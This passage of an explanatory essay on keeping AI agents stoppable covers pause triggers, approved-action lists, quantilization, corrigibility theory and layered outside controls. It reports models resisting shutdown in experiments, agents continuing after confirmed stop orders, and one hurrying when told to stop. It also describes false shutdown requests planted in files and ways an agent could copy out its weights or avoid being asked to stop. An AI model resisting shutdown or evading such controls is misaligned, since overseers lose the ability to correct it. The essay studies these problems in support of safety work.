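False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose each test has 400 tasks and the system solves about half of them. The difference between two runs will then typically have a random error of about 3.5 percentage points. If a rise of 7 points triggers a pause, a system with no new ability will pause after about 2.3% of tests. If each round tests 100 abilities, about nine in ten rounds will end in a needless pause. A trigger of 13 points would reduce this to about one in a hundred, but a system that gained 10 points in a dangerous ability would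 usually keep working. The developer could halve the trigger without causing more false alarms by using four times as many tasks, which would cost four times as much.

If nearly every alarm is false, people will probably start approving restarts without much thought. The agent may also have a reason to avoid the pause, because it cannot finish its task while suspended.

### Approved-action planning

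Yudkowsky also suggests that an agent should take only the kinds of action its users have approved. This differs from forbidding certain kinds of action mainly when the agent gains new options. Suppose an agent knows 1,000 kinds of action, 50 of them harmful. Its users have either forbidden 45 of the harmful ones or approved 300 harmless ones. The agent then discovers another 1,000 kinds, 100 of them harmful.

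| | Harmful actions allowed before | Harmful actions allowed after | Harmless actions allowed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden actions | 5 | 105 | 1,850 |
| List of approved actions | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The approved list works no matter how many options the agent discovers or how quickly it finds them, so the developer doesn't need a bound on either. The drawback is that 1,550 harmless actions go unused until somebody approves them.

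The agent has to generalise from examples because real actions are not already sorted into kinds. If people have approved 500 emails to suppliers, the agent has to work out whether it may also write to a new supplier or send an existing one a contract. With a narrow rule it would constantly have to ask, while a broad rule might allow something nobody had in mind. Yudkowsky favours narrow rules.

Researchers disagree about how well trained systems generalise. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar built a mathematical model in which an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, so its training does not guide it in new situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this implausible, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake will probably not steal other kinds either, even those it has never encountered. Current models usually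 behave much like this. However, a planner looks for the action that best serves its goal, and the best of the actions that barely count as approved may be strange.

Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful plan. An agent that may read files, compress them and send emails could leak a company's secrets using only those actions. With 50 approved actions there are about 10¹⁷ possible plans of ten steps, far too many for people to check one by one. People would have to approve kinds of plan instead, and the agent would again have to generalise.

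### Quantilization

A developer can also limit how hard an agent searches for the best action. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, proposed a method called *quantilization*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the method starts from a distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. The agent ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal and chooses at random from the best fraction *q*.

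Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in this trusted distribution, and let *c*(*a*) be the harm it does, which is zero or more. The best fraction has a total probability of *q*, so the agent picks each action in it with probability *p*(*a*) ÷ *q* and never picks any other. Its expected harm is therefore

(sum of *p*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) over the best fraction) ÷ *q*.

The trusted distribution's own expected harm is the sum of *p*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) over all actions. Adding the remaining actions cannot make the sum smaller, so

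expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the trusted distribution ÷ *q*.

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as sampling from the trusted distribution, and one with *q* = 0.01 causes at most 100 times as much.

Suppose a person would choose a disastrous plan one time in a million. An agent that always takes the top-ranked plan will choose it if it ranks first. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses it at most one time in 10,000, wherever it ranks. A more capable agent may rank plans very differently, but the bound still holds because no ranking can make a plan more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution.

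A simple approximation is to draw 100 plans from the trusted distribution and carry out the best. The agent can choose a disastrous plan only if it draws one, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 10,000.

Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing serves the agent's goal better while giving the same guarantee. *When to use quantilization* explains why penalising an agent for unusual actions is not enough. The agent may still settle on one fixed action, which could do unlimited harm that its goal ignores.

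The drawback of this safety is that the agent rarely does anything that people would almost never think of. If a person would come up with a cure for a disease one time in a billion, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would choose it at most one time in ten million.

The bound also covers only one choice. Suppose a disaster takes ten steps, and a person would take each with a probability of 1%. The probability that the person takes all ten is 10⁻²⁰. A quantilizer that chose each step separately with *q* = 0.01 might be certain to take all ten, if each ranked in the best 1%. Over *n* choices, the factor can grow to (1 ÷ *q*)^*n*.

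Choosing the whole ten-step plan at once would bring the factor back to 100, but the agent would then have to decide in advance how to react to anything it might learn. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated choices and gives an efficient way to compute those choices, assuming that the costs are independent. That assumption fails in the ten-step disaster because the steps cause harm only in combination.

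An unsafe starting distribution weakens the guarantee too. If 1% of the plans in it are disastrous, a quantilizer that can make them up to 100 times more likely could choose a disastrous plan every time. Developers would probably get their distribution by training a model to imitate people, and the imitation might choose a disastrous plan one time in 10,000 even if no real person ever would. The quantilizer could raise that to one time in 100. New access can also make familiar actions more harmful. For example, running a faulty program does more damage on a computer that controls a power station.

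The derivation assumes that an action can have hidden harms but no hidden benefits. But people often make small checks that prevent accidents, and an agent may skip these checks if its ranking doesn't count their value. According to *When to use quantilization*, if hidden effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, the only way to get any guarantee is to copy the trusted distribution exactly.

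### Corrigibility in theory

A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or switch it off and has no incentive to resist. Nate Soares and colleagues set out conditions for this in 2015, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates them. The agent must shut down when asked, not try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, ensure that any successors it builds also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its goal.

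People would not need to be able to overpower a corrigible agent, so they would not need a firm limit on its power to resist them. But someone would still have to ask it to stop before it did serious harm, so they would need warning time unless the agent also paused itself.

The incentive to resist is hard to remove. As Thorstad explains, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that an agent whose preferences meet six conditions will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it would rather keep running, and try to get them to press it if it would rather shut down. For example, if the agent values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 9, keeping people away from the button is worth up to 1 to it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that patience and the ability to tell better options from worse ones make an agent useful but can also strengthen this incentive.

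Thorstad replies that a request to shut down gives the agent new information. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something unpleasant it has found but drops it when told to. An agent that cares what people want should likewise take an urgent request as a sign that carrying on might be disastrous. He thinks Thornley's theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if we also assume the agent would be badly confused about what people want, or largely indifferent to it.

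The *off-switch game*, a mathematical model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows how uncertainty can make an agent defer to a person. Suppose the agent's plan is worth +10 if good and −20 if bad. The agent can act at once, or wait for a person to either approve the plan or switch the agent off. Being switched off is worth 0.

| Agent's confidence that the plan is good | How often the person judges correctly | Expected value of going ahead | Expected value of waiting |
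|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 4 | 8 |
| 80% | 70% | 4 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 60% | 4 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 95% | 9.7 | 9.4 |

The agent does better by waiting in the first two cases and by going ahead in the other two. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the result weakens if the person is irrational or the agent is overconfident. An agent that became much better than people at judging plans could lose its reason to wait even if its confidence were justified.

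Nayebi gives the agent five goals in order of priority instead of relying on its uncertainty. The agent should defer to people, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and, last, do its task. He uses several goals because he proves that no single reward function can meet all the conditions in every environment of a broad class. In a single round, an agent that follows the goals perfectly waits for approval. If it has learned them imperfectly, its chance of failure is at most proportional to the size of the errors.

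The guarantee is much weaker over several rounds. Let *γ* be how much the agent values a reward in the next round, relative to the same reward now. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2*γ* ÷ (1 − *γ*) times the largest possible reward in a round. The smallest margin is less than a quarter of that reward, so *γ* must be below 1/9, and an agent that short-sighted could hardly manage a long project. The bound on failure also rises. With *γ* = 0.1 and the same errors, it is 111 times as large over three rounds as over one, and about 1.1 billion times as large over ten.

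Thornley has proposed an agent with no preference between running for a longer or shorter time. It compares two courses of action only if they last equally long, so it has no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained language models and simple grid-world agents to behave this way. They measured usefulness against the best possible result for a run of the same length, and the grid-world agents scored 11% and 18% higher than conventionally trained ones.

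In a setting unlike their training, the language models could also influence their shutdown at a cost. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a post on the same work, reports that the average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for a Qwen model and from 42% to 23% for a Llama model. This is progress, but 30% is far too high for us to rely on the design.

Thorstad objects to the measure of usefulness. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent would choose the long run. An agent that is indifferent to length would choose each run half the time and collect 50.5 coins on average, yet it would get the highest possible score for usefulness. The loss can be arbitrarily large if longer runs offer enough extra coins.

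Restricting what an agent can gain might also remove the incentive. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an agent that is sealed in a room with a human operator and cares only about the reward it receives before the operator opens the door. They argue that the agent would keep to its task even if it became omniscient, because power over the outside world cannot increase that reward. This covers the Omni Test's condition of unlimited knowledge but not of unlimited power, because the argument assumes that no information can leave the room while the door is closed. The design is also "not remotely tractable", since the agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

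### How current models respond to shutdown requests

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of attempts. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by telling them exactly how to shut down. Unclear instructions may therefore have caused much of the resistance.

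Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models. They inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming work, 63,000 times in all, and let the models check each sender's digital signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. In a smaller experiment without signatures, Biyani and colleagues also hid false shutdown requests in files and search results that the models read as they worked. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks at a computer's command line:

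| Model | Did not stop when asked, with signature check | Did not stop when asked, without check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

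Without signatures, the models that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to be the easiest for an outsider to stop. An attacker could exploit this to switch off an agent defending a network. A signature check makes real requests easier to recognise, and six of the seven models complied more often when they had one.

Some models kept working even after confirming that a request to stop was genuine. In sessions recorded from real developers' work, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed the request. The models often kept going to finish the task. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because its budget was running out, it treated the order as a reason to hurry.

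These tests measure what a model does after someone asks it to stop, so a model that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing tasks users had given them, and an agent with bad aims of its own might resist much more.

### Layers that fail for different reasons

Because nobody can guarantee that an agent will stop when asked, *The Law of Stop* recommends gates and permissions outside the agent that work without its cooperation. Estimates of the agent's power help in designing these controls. Suppose a model's weights take up a million megabytes, and its servers can send out only one megabyte a second. Copying the weights out would take more than 11 days, so a team that checks the traffic every day should notice. If the agent compressed the weights tenfold, copying them would still take just over a day.

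This barrier would fail if the agent found another connection, so it should be a backup to a design that gives the agent no incentive to copy itself.

Extra layers help much less if they share an assumption. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They judged that four could fail if AI capabilities grew extremely or suddenly, including training on human ratings and debate between AI systems. All four need a person or another AI to judge or supervise the system, and a large enough gain could leave that overseer too far behind to do this. Six could fail if the AI generalised dangerously from its training. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on reasoning instead of experiments. Two of the techniques with the fewest weaknesses would make AI substantially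 less capable, and Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would accept this.

When one AI model checks another, the check may not be very independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that a single model writes, defends and tests. A flaw the model cannot recognise would get past all three stages. Different models also make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

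If developers instilled automatic pausing, approved-action planning and corrigibility through the same training, one flaw in that training could undermine all three. Suppose a model's pausing and its willingness to shut down each have a 5% chance of failing, including a 4% chance that the training generalised badly and ruined both. The chance of both failing is then at least 4%. Pairing the pause instead with a limit on network speed that has a 10% chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, would reduce the chance of both failing to 0.5%, even though the speed limit is less reliable than the willingness to shut down.
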